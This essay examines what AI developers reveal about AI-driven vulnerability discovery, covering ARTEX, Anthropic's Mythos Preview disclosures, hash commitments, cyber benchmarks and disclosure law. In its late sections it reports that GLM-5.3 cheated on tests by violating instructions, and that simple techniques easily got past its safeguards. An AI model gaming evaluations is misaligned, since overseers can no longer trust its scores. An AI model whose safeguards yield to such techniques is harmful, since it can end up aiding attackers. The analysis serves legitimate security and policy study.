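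ARTEX's record is also a poor guide to what would happen if more discovery methods became public. The attacks mostly exploited leaked keys, weak passwords and flaws that defenders already knew about. KJLH's *What is ARTEX*, a reprint of an ABC News article, reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian see nothing new in the weaknesses ARTEX exploits. Attackers who can get in with a leaked password have little reason to spend thousands of dollars looking for a zero-day.

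ARTEX is also a finished program, whereas many write-ups only describe a method that the reader must turn into software. A description of how to rank files by likely danger gives an attacker much less immediate help than a tool that accepts a company's name and starts work. The open-source scaffolds for finding flaws, such as nano-analyzer and OpenHack, are closer to ARTEX, but they output a list of suspected bugs that someone still has to check and exploit.

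The distinction has limits. According to the FBI, ARTEX is good at exploiting systems that get less attention from security teams, such as supplier portals and employees' applications. Companies often write this software for themselves, so nobody may have found its flaws before. Italy's incident response team also saw agents combine minor vulnerabilities into complex attacks. An agent that does this discovers something new, even if each flaw is of a familiar kind. But such a discovery affects one organisation, whereas a new flaw in FreeBSD or Firefox can affect everyone who uses them.

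### What attackers would have built anyway

Cisco Talos says the open release of ARTEX "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the release led to more attacks. Measuring how much the release helped attackers would require knowing what the same groups would have done without ARTEX. Some would have used Cairn or PentAGI, and others would have built their own tools, as several attackers already had.

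In November 2025, eight months before ARTEX appeared, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI agent to coordinate their work. Anthropic gave the campaign the highest score on its risk scale, although the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk groups. It attributes the higher score to how the attackers organised the agent, and expects such scaffolds to become what sets the most dangerous attackers apart. If so, publishing a good scaffold gives away something valuable, although this case shows that a capable group did not need ARTEX.

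Hephaestus, a private framework that Talos examined, provides similar evidence. It uses more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 sets of instructions, and can run an operation without human help, from first surveying a target to gaining lasting access. Over several months, its operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos expects such private tools to become more common because AI can write much of their code and use their logs to improve them.

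Attackers may not need long to build their own agent. CyberInsider reports that in the second quarter of 2026, before ARTEX was available, a criminal built and launched a large operation to steal passwords and keys in less than six hours. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of ready-made instructions for agents. If those instructions came from a public source, though, the attacker did use published material. According to SecurityWeek, a Chinese state group has been experimenting with AI tools to build its own automated system for exploiting flaws.

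Less skilled attackers may have had more to gain. Talos describes a Turkish speaker who hijacked file-sharing programs to mine cryptocurrency and wanted several AI agents to work in parallel on instructions sent by phone. Talos found no evidence that this system ever worked. ARTEX provides much of what this person was trying to build, including the planning and division of work. Someone like this, who understands computer systems but programs poorly, is probably among the people a published agent helps most.

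Other evidence suggests that attacks have increased overall. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin his team was seeing more active attacks than ever, and Hultquist said some incident response firms were turning cases away. But Rubin also said open-weight models were approaching the abilities of the best models, which would have helped attackers even without ARTEX. Some of the most visible trouble in November had no known connection to AI. Sabin lists outages at Microsoft, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, and an attack that infected about 178 major websites, apparently without AI.

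Vapor Panda, a well-resourced group, could probably have built its own agent, but it used ARTEX and put a person in charge of the main decisions. The published tool must have saved it some work, but this may have been only a few days' worth, given how quickly others have built similar systems.

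## How do AI developers decide what to reveal about their methods?

Developers can't rely on withdrawing a tool later, so they have to decide what to reveal before they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Project Zero have each published a policy on when they reveal a flaw, but none of these policies covers prompts, scaffolds or any other part of a discovery method. The only evidence of the companies' views on revealing methods is what they have published and the reasons they gave for it.

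A clause in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* comes closest to a rule on methods. When a finding reflects a pattern that affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to warn their maintainers before the finding becomes public. The clause applies only to findings, although a good discovery method also affects many projects.

### Anthropic's reasons in April 2026

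Carlini and colleagues published technical details so that researchers and practitioners could understand exactly how they tested Mythos Preview. They also advised defenders to start designing scaffolds with the models already on sale. They worried that AI companies might release models carelessly, but did not discuss whether attackers could also use their scaffold. They seem to have regarded the model as the dangerous part, which was reasonable when the scaffold was so simple. The same reasoning would not justify publishing a much better scaffold that works with any model.

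They were more explicit about exploits. Their two long walkthroughs covered Linux flaws whose patches were over a year old. Both exploits also needed a network administration permission that, they said, is off by default and disabled on most hardened machines. They concluded that the walkthroughs posed no additional risk.

This is too strong. Carlini and colleagues introduced the same walkthroughs by noting that N-days cause much of the real harm, because many systems never got the patch. A year is long enough for most organisations to install a fix, but attackers look for the ones that didn't. The special permission probably helps less than it seems to, because an administrator who hardens a server is likely to patch it as well, so both conditions tend to protect the same machines.

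The walkthroughs would have saved little work for attackers who had a model like Mythos Preview, which had built each exploit in a day or less for under $2,000. That would have been a better defence of publishing them, but in April few people outside Anthropic and its partners had such a model, and the walkthroughs were worth more to everyone else.

Anthropic also did not treat the two conditions as a rule. In the same post, published only 12 days after the patch, Carlini and colleagues outlined how the FreeBSD exploit worked, although the attack requires no login. Calif had already shown that the flaw was exploitable, and Anthropic's policy allows early publication when the details are public. The exception is sensible, but it means that the age of the patch did not determine whether Anthropic published the outline.

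Anthropic's other reason was to warn defenders. Much of the advice in the post, such as installing patches faster and automating the response to attacks, follows from the single finding that the model can turn a patch into an exploit quickly and cheaply. An administrator can act on that finding without knowing how the exploit rearranged the kernel's memory. The walkthroughs let experts check the claim, and administrators are more likely to heed a warning that experts believe.

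### Does waiting after a patch still help?

By November, Project Zero and Anthropic had both revised their disclosure timetables because AI had made attackers faster. Project Zero used to hold back the details of a flaw for 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Natalie Silvanovich announced the end of this practice on 13 November. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that the wait creates "a false sense of secrecy".

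With few exceptions, Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. At least until the period shrinks, vendors who fix flaws quickly get more time for their users to install the patch than under the old rule. A flaw fixed on day 10 used to become public around day 40, and now becomes public on day 90. A flaw fixed on day 80 used to become public around day 110, but now also becomes public on day 90, which leaves users only ten days to install the patch.

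Three days later, Anthropic kept its own wait but shortened it from 45 days to 30. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The main reason is rediscovery, which Anthropic sees more often as models improve. The security firm VulnCheck had expected this when it looked at Anthropic's backlog earlier in the year.

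Withholding details for 30 days after a patch hides very little from an attacker with a model as strong as Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from recent patches in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker with a weaker model, or none, might need the published details to succeed. The wait is probably still worthwhile for now, but it will protect fewer people as strong models become more widely available.

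### Proving possession with a hash

Because most of their findings were unpatched in April, Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify. They used cryptographic commitments as a partial remedy. These rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two files that give the same string. The procedure has four steps:

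1. Anthropic writes a report or an exploit and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a standard hash function, and gets a string of 56 characters.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the file private.
4. Once the flaw is fixed or the deadline has passed, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the earlier string.

If the strings match, Anthropic had exactly that file when it published the string, because nobody could have written a different file later that matched the string. A match doesn't show that the file is correct or important. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the files could be empty. A match also doesn't show that a model did the work, because an exploit that a person wrote by hand would pass the same check.

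Anthropic has since extended the system to its public dashboard, which listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November. According to the dashboard, the date beside each commitment comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. An outsider who wants proof should therefore rely on the day the hash first appeared in public.

A company could also abuse such a list by publishing hashes of thousands of guesses and revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell what was wrong with it.

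The file behind each dashboard entry lists the project, the flaw's location, severity ratings, steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of any exploit. It has no field for the prompt, the scaffold, the cost or the run log. Opening a commitment therefore lets readers check what Anthropic found but not how it found it. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the run log and release the log later. This would make claims about autonomy easier to check but would not prove them, since someone could edit the log before hashing it.

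### Which commitments has Anthropic opened?

The April post contained 15 hashes, and Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each one with a link to the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 17 July, the post still showed all 15. Anthropic had not necessarily broken its promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

Anthropic has made many of the dashboard's entries public, and by November the dashboard linked about 95 public CVE records to the company's findings. Some resemble flaws from the April post. One is in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust, which fits the post's description of an unnamed monitor. Others are a way around certificate checks in the cryptography library Botan and a FreeBSD flaw that gives an ordinary user full control.

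These are probably the same flaws, but the matching descriptions do not prove it. The dashboard uses a longer version of SHA-3 and a standard file format, so its hashes would differ from the April ones even for the same flaw. To confirm a match, a reader would need the original April file to check against the April hash.

Anthropic has also been slow to publish by its own standards. In November it said that some serious flaws were still not public after their 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may have protected users, but it also made outsiders wait longer to check Anthropic's findings.

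### The five attacks of October 2026

On 27 October, Anthropic published *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), its most detailed account yet of attacks on widely used software. It describes five attack chains, which Anthropic built with "an unreleased, internal research model". The table draws on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

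| Target | What the attack does | What it needs | Age of the fix on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a web page, with standard Chrome on a Mac | 7 days |
| Linux | Gives full control over the network, without a login | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections | 12 days |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites the user is signed in to | One visit to a web page | About 4 months |
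| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests | About 6 months |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Fixed, according to Anthropic, but with no public date |

Neither of the April conditions applied here. The Chrome attack worked on a standard installation, and its fix was a week old. Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and longer if an unusually large number of systems were affected. It is debatable whether the post gave "full" details of the Chrome and Linux attacks, but it included enough about Chrome for The Hacker News to name the parts of the browser that contained the four flaws and give the order in which the attack used them.

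There is a reasonable case for publishing so soon. Chrome updates itself on most computers, and a warning about a serious attack may persuade people to restart their browser. The case is weaker for Linux servers, which administrators often update by hand.

Outsiders can verify much about the flaws. The patches exist, Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with specific fixes, and Anthropic says Google has fixed 62 of the flaws it reported in Chrome, all of high or critical severity. But the public record of the Windows flaw does not identify who found it.

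Outsiders can verify much less about the method. In October, Anthropic said the attacks took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but it did not say what people did at each step. It did not name the model, and none of the post's seven chapters is about the scaffold. This was nearly the opposite of its approach in April, when it named the model, explained the scaffold and gave some of the costs but hid most of the flaws.

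Safety is a poor explanation for these omissions. Outsiders can't use the model, so knowing its name wouldn't help an attacker. An account of the human help might show attackers how much expertise they would need, but this is a small risk compared with describing the attacks themselves. Readers also need this account to judge what the model did alone.

Three of the October attacks also resemble items in the April post, which included a smartphone lock screen bypass, a remote operating system crash, and a browser exploit that reads data from other sites. This may be a coincidence, because a strong model can find many flaws of each kind. If they are the same flaws, Anthropic credited them to Mythos Preview in April and to an unnamed research model in October. The April files would show whether they are the same.

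### What OpenAI and Google reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to uncover far more flaws, but they drew opposite conclusions about deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI set no deadline because models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix and need closer work with maintainers. Anthropic shortened its deadlines 17 months later, after seeing different models find the same bugs. OpenAI's reasoning made more sense when developers could expect a flaw to stay secret while a maintainer worked on it.

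Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only if the maintainer agrees. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. A security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI sends it.

OpenAI credits its findings to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" (Aardvark is its security agent), and may also credit particular people or systems. Readers learn little from these credits about how the agent works or how much people helped it. If a maintainer never consents to publication, outsiders may learn nothing about the flaw or the method.

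Google has been fairly open about parts of its methods. In November 2024, its Big Sleep team wrote about a flaw that its AI agent had found in SQLite. The team published extracts from the agent's run and explained that the agent had started from recent changes to the code. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, so the post put few users at risk. The extracts were still useful to anyone who wanted to build a similar agent.

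In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a notice about a week after it reports a flaw. Each notice names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notices are meant to alert companies that build the product into their own software, so that they are ready to pass on the fix. They reveal nothing about the method used to find the flaw, but an attacker can learn from them which product to search. That mattered less in 2025, when searching a named product for an unknown flaw took more skill.

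Developers can also restrict what their partners reveal. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting members of Project Glasswing share their findings with outsiders. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared outside the programme, which excluded most financial supervisors. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to do something similar. The debate was again about flaws, and it produced no rule for publishing scaffolds like the one Cloudflare had released that same month.

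### Smaller firms often reveal more

The security company Hacktron AI has published several of the facts that Anthropic left out in October. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that the work took a week, $2,283 and 2.3 billion tokens, plus about 20 hours of human time getting the model out of dead ends. These figures make it much easier to judge what the model contributed, and they show that it was far from autonomous.

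Hacktron was less cautious about timing. It targeted the chat program Discord's built-in copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. The researcher noted that Anthropic's own desktop program was still running the version of Chrome that the flaw came from. Carlini and colleagues would not have published such an account under the conditions they gave for publishing their Linux walkthroughs.

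*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), Hacktron's best-known write-up, describes how its team broke into OpenAI in July 2026. The team asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine an image-processing library used by OpenAI's public forum, and Claude found that the forum's copy lacked some security fixes. The team combined this with a flaw in OpenAI's login system, took over employees' accounts and reached internal code less than 72 hours after the first discovery.

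They published the account on 13 September, 47 days after the makers of the forum software issued their advisory, and left out one link at OpenAI's request. But they warned that many other applications using the same library were very likely still vulnerable, which was useful both to people who run those applications and to anyone hoping to attack them. The write-up also conveys a simple method that works on other targets, which is to ask a model to look for old fixes missing from a particular copy of the software.

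John McIntosh of the small firm Umbriel describes the division of labour in more detail, with a section on what the human did. His article, *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026), reports that frontier models, starting from an empty directory and a goal, took 76 minutes to find a Windows zero-day with some human help. It also reports that open-weight models found the flaw, in most cases with a nudge.

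Small firms have less to lose from this kind of openness. They don't own the models, so naming one gives away no secret, and reporting a low cost makes their work look efficient. Hacktron and Umbriel do not appear to have published a rule on methods either. They seem to decide what to reveal based on what each write-up is meant to demonstrate.

### Credibility, recruitment, sales and trade secrets

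Every developer that publishes a method has something to gain besides safer software. Anthropic needed people to believe its claims in April, and some didn't. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) said the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". flyingpenguin's harsher critique, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, objected that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities appeared in the launch posts but not in the model's 244-page system card. The walkthroughs and commitments were partly an answer to doubts like these.

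The April post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, including some for offensive security researchers, the people most likely to admire a difficult exploit. It also advised defenders to start using the best available models, naming Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but mentioning other companies' models too. The advice was good, and Anthropic would profit if people followed it. Hacktron likewise warned readers about the image library and invited them to get in touch if they needed help.

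Such motives mostly encourage publication, but trade secrecy discourages it. Anthropic has released a reference scaffold that anyone can use, but it keeps private the one behind OSS Scanner, which impressed pancake. Keeping it private denies it to attackers, but also to competitors who sell similar scans.

Anthropic continues to publish methods. On 2 December, Fleischer, Matrosov and colleagues at the company compared four ways of using language models to find logic flaws, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest worked best. A company gives up little by describing a simple method, since rivals could easily have tried it. A harder test of openness would be a complicated scaffold that beats everyone else's, which a careful company and a secretive one would both withhold.

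As soon as Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, some sceptics suspected that the company lacked the computing power to offer the model widely, Hacktron AI reported that month. Outsiders cannot tell from a limited release alone whether the reason is danger, cost or both.

One way to tell whether a developer withheld information out of caution or commercial secrecy is to ask whether it would help an attacker. Details of unpatched flaws plainly would, so caution is a convincing reason to withhold them. It is not a convincing reason to withhold the name of the October model or the number of hours people spent helping it. The private scaffold could help both attackers and rivals, and Anthropic has published no rule that would show which concern led it to keep the scaffold private.

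## What do developers reveal about how well their models can hack?

Attackers can't copy a technique from a capability score, as they could from a prompt or a scaffold, but they can learn that an approach works and which model to look for. Defenders and governments learn roughly how long they have to prepare.

The risk of publishing how well a model can hack depends mostly on whether attackers can get the model. When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results in April 2026, attackers who read them could not download the model, which was available only to selected partners. A high score for an open-weight model is much more useful to attackers, because anyone can run that model.

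The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimates that open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. By that estimate, an open model with Mythos Preview's cyber ability was due between August and November.

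In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, and Anthropic soon judged it to be in the same class. A defender who had prepared for the earliest date in the forecast would have been almost three months late.

### What system cards contain

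Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and testing. In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public results of about fifteen cyber tests, many of them from system cards and launch posts. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how much these documents differ.

OpenAI's cards include hacking contests, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and attacks on 34 web applications whose source code the model cannot see. They also cover 15 simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported results on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini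 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. The measure counts only complete runs, so a model that scored zero could have failed at the start or just before the end.

Developers also count successes differently. OpenAI counts a scenario on its simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, whereas the CyScenarioBench figures are the share of individual attempts that succeed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) by OpenAI's method and 10% by CyScenarioBench's.

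Which figure matters more depends on the attack. Someone building an exploit on their own computer can make 16 attempts and keep one that works. But Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt against a live target.

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities, or 17%. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of these vulnerabilities let an attacker run code. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the tasks that can be solved.

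When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on recent Windows patches, it turned the safeguards off. This is the right way to find out what an attacker could do after getting around them, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can do. Readers also need a figure for how often the safeguards fail, which developers publish less consistently.

The published tests have two more serious gaps. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and only one of the tests it gathered was explicitly about defence. Governments and companies can therefore learn a lot from system cards about how well a model builds attacks, but much less about how well it finds flaws or helps stop attackers.

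Anthropic's own test, which uses the OSS-Fuzz projects, comes closer to measuring discovery, but Anthropic has not released it. It did publish the dataset and scaffold for SCONE-bench, along with the results. In SCONE-bench, a model attacks smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Other researchers can therefore repeat the test, but a scaffold for attacking old contracts may also work on new ones.

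### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Cheng and colleagues explain why Anthropic's evidence in April was hard to check. No public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had the model look for new flaws in real software. A benchmark made of old, patched flaws can be published in full, but most of the new flaws had to stay secret until someone fixed them. Apart from the cryptographic commitments, outsiders had only a few selected demonstrations and had to trust Anthropic about the rest.

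Critics objected almost immediately. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the flyingpenguin blog, attacked the headline figures and the design of the tests. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic also wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what people had contributed.

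The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie were more sympathetic in Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and that holding the model back was evidence that it was serious. But they said the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged safe code. Without that number, nobody could tell how much expert work the model still needed.

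Schneier and Lie also doubted that results on browsers and the Linux kernel reveal much about how well models would do on medical devices or industrial control systems, because models do best on software like the code they were trained on. They feared that an attacker who knew such a field could supply the expertise the model lacked. A commenter replied that such software is usually so insecure that nobody needs Mythos to break it. In either case, a hospital can't judge its own risk from a model's score on Firefox.

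Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, but gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This is much better than an unchecked claim. According to Epoch AI, though, the complete runs are available for download for every model except Mythos Preview. Those runs may have been withheld for a good reason, since they would contain working exploits, but most researchers still can't see how Mythos Preview achieved the best result.

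AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. Tom Quinn pointed out that AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is probably what a bank or a government department most wants to know.

### What Epoch AI found

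Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploit writing, so Mythos Preview's lead is strong evidence of a jump in that ability, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the jump was modest or large.

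The review also helps explain why GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, as sceptics had pointed out. Some evaluators had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other tests were too easy for both models to show a difference. When AISI tested the stronger version on one of its hardest simulated networks, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Publishing the model version with every score could have prevented much of the confusion.

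Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence of how well models find flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations made public, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. By the end of May, one objection to Anthropic's claims therefore no longer held. One of Schneier's commenters had written in mid-April that there was no evidence for the claims because there was no flood of critical flaws being patched.

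The model may not have caused the flood, however. Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. At curl, where maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that older models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

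The curl result also bears on the false alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked for. Curl's maintainers and engineers at Cloudflare both said that the model raised few false alarms. Curl had only four to check, but those were four of the model's five reports. On code with few flaws left, even a careful model will be wrong in a large share of its reports.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. The public evidence seems to support this, but someone would have to run old and new models on the same unfamiliar code with the same budget to settle the question.

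Other commentators were also divided. Wiblin, who had presented an explainer that some people called alarmist, put the chance at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argued that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold at which its cyber abilities became "quite scary". This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because Epoch AI's trend does not adjust for size. It makes little difference to a defender whether the improvement came from a better method or a bigger model.

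Policymakers responded while the dispute continued. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged them to treat the model as a national security risk that required urgent action. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

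### Publishing scores for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and advertised its hacking ability. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came third behind both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The CyberGym result is less impressive than it looks, because a model taking the test gets a description of the flaw and only has to cause the crash. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, nevertheless presents CyberGym as a test of vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI had already judged the benchmark "essentially saturated" in June, so small differences near the top are weak evidence of differences in ability.

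Z.ai's ExploitGym score needs similar care. The standard test gives every model two hours, but Z.ai adjusted the limit for each model's speed. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that Z.ai disclosed this in a footnote released with the weights but not in the announcement. Adjusting the limit may be a fairer way to compare models running on different hardware, but it means the score can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 157.

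For a rival or an attacker, the most useful sentence in the model card may be one without a score. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that further training alone more than doubled its results on exploit benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is free to download, so a well-funded group now knows that it is a good enough starting point for similar gains. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model on cyber tasks.

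Z.ai held back the weights for eleven days for safety testing with selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Once the weights were out, Z.ai could no longer control who used them.

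Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. In the main comparison, reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance.

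Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that these abilities could help defenders too. They warned anyone who runs exposed systems that they can no longer count on strong exploit writing being scarce. But they also named the model, which shows attackers what to download, and reported that its refusals are easy to overcome. Ahmed (2026) covered the post for a computer hardware site in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

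Still, attackers probably learned little from the post that they could not have learned elsewhere. Z.ai had been advertising the scores for six weeks. Twelve days before Anthropic's post, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. The bypass rates were more specific, but anyone running the model could have found out in an afternoon whether it refused. Defenders gained more from the post because they have less reason to run that test themselves.

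Anthropic also gained from the post, because it sells competing models and the post presents its restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders that Z.ai's release ended. Still, outside tests broadly support the findings. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that the model still trails the leading ones. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

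*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught the model violating instructions in a separate set of tests. Such cheating can inflate a score unless someone checks how the model reached each answer. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview captured the hidden string 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given. That difference matters to a researcher measuring a particular skill, even though a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

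On whether the warning has come true, Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Six weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote an exploit. But Lambert has a point, because attackers mostly ran ARTEX on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, so price may matter more to them than a top score on an exploit benchmark.

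Governments have continued to publish such scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) stated which American model GLM-5.2 matched in cyber ability and described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. For Kimi K3, another open-weight model, CAISI showed on how many ExploitBench tasks the model reached each milestone toward a full exploit. A table like this helps defenders more than a single percentage, because they can see which of their protections still stop the model. Attackers can see this too, but they could also learn it by running the model themselves.

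### What the law requires

Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, but neither requires developers to publish a particular score.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a model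 that makes a skilled criminal ten times faster but leaves the criminal in control of the attack.

The law lets a company redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore withhold details of unpatched flaws, which is sensible. It could also withhold a scaffold as a trade secret, but it would have to give that reason, so readers would know whether the redaction was for safety or commercial reasons.

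One of Schneier's commenters suggested a truth-in-advertising rule, under which a company that publishes only part of the evidence would share responsibility for the false impressions it creates. California's law comes fairly close. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An exaggerated claim about a model's hacking ability could in principle violate the law, but a selection of true and impressive examples would be hard to challenge.

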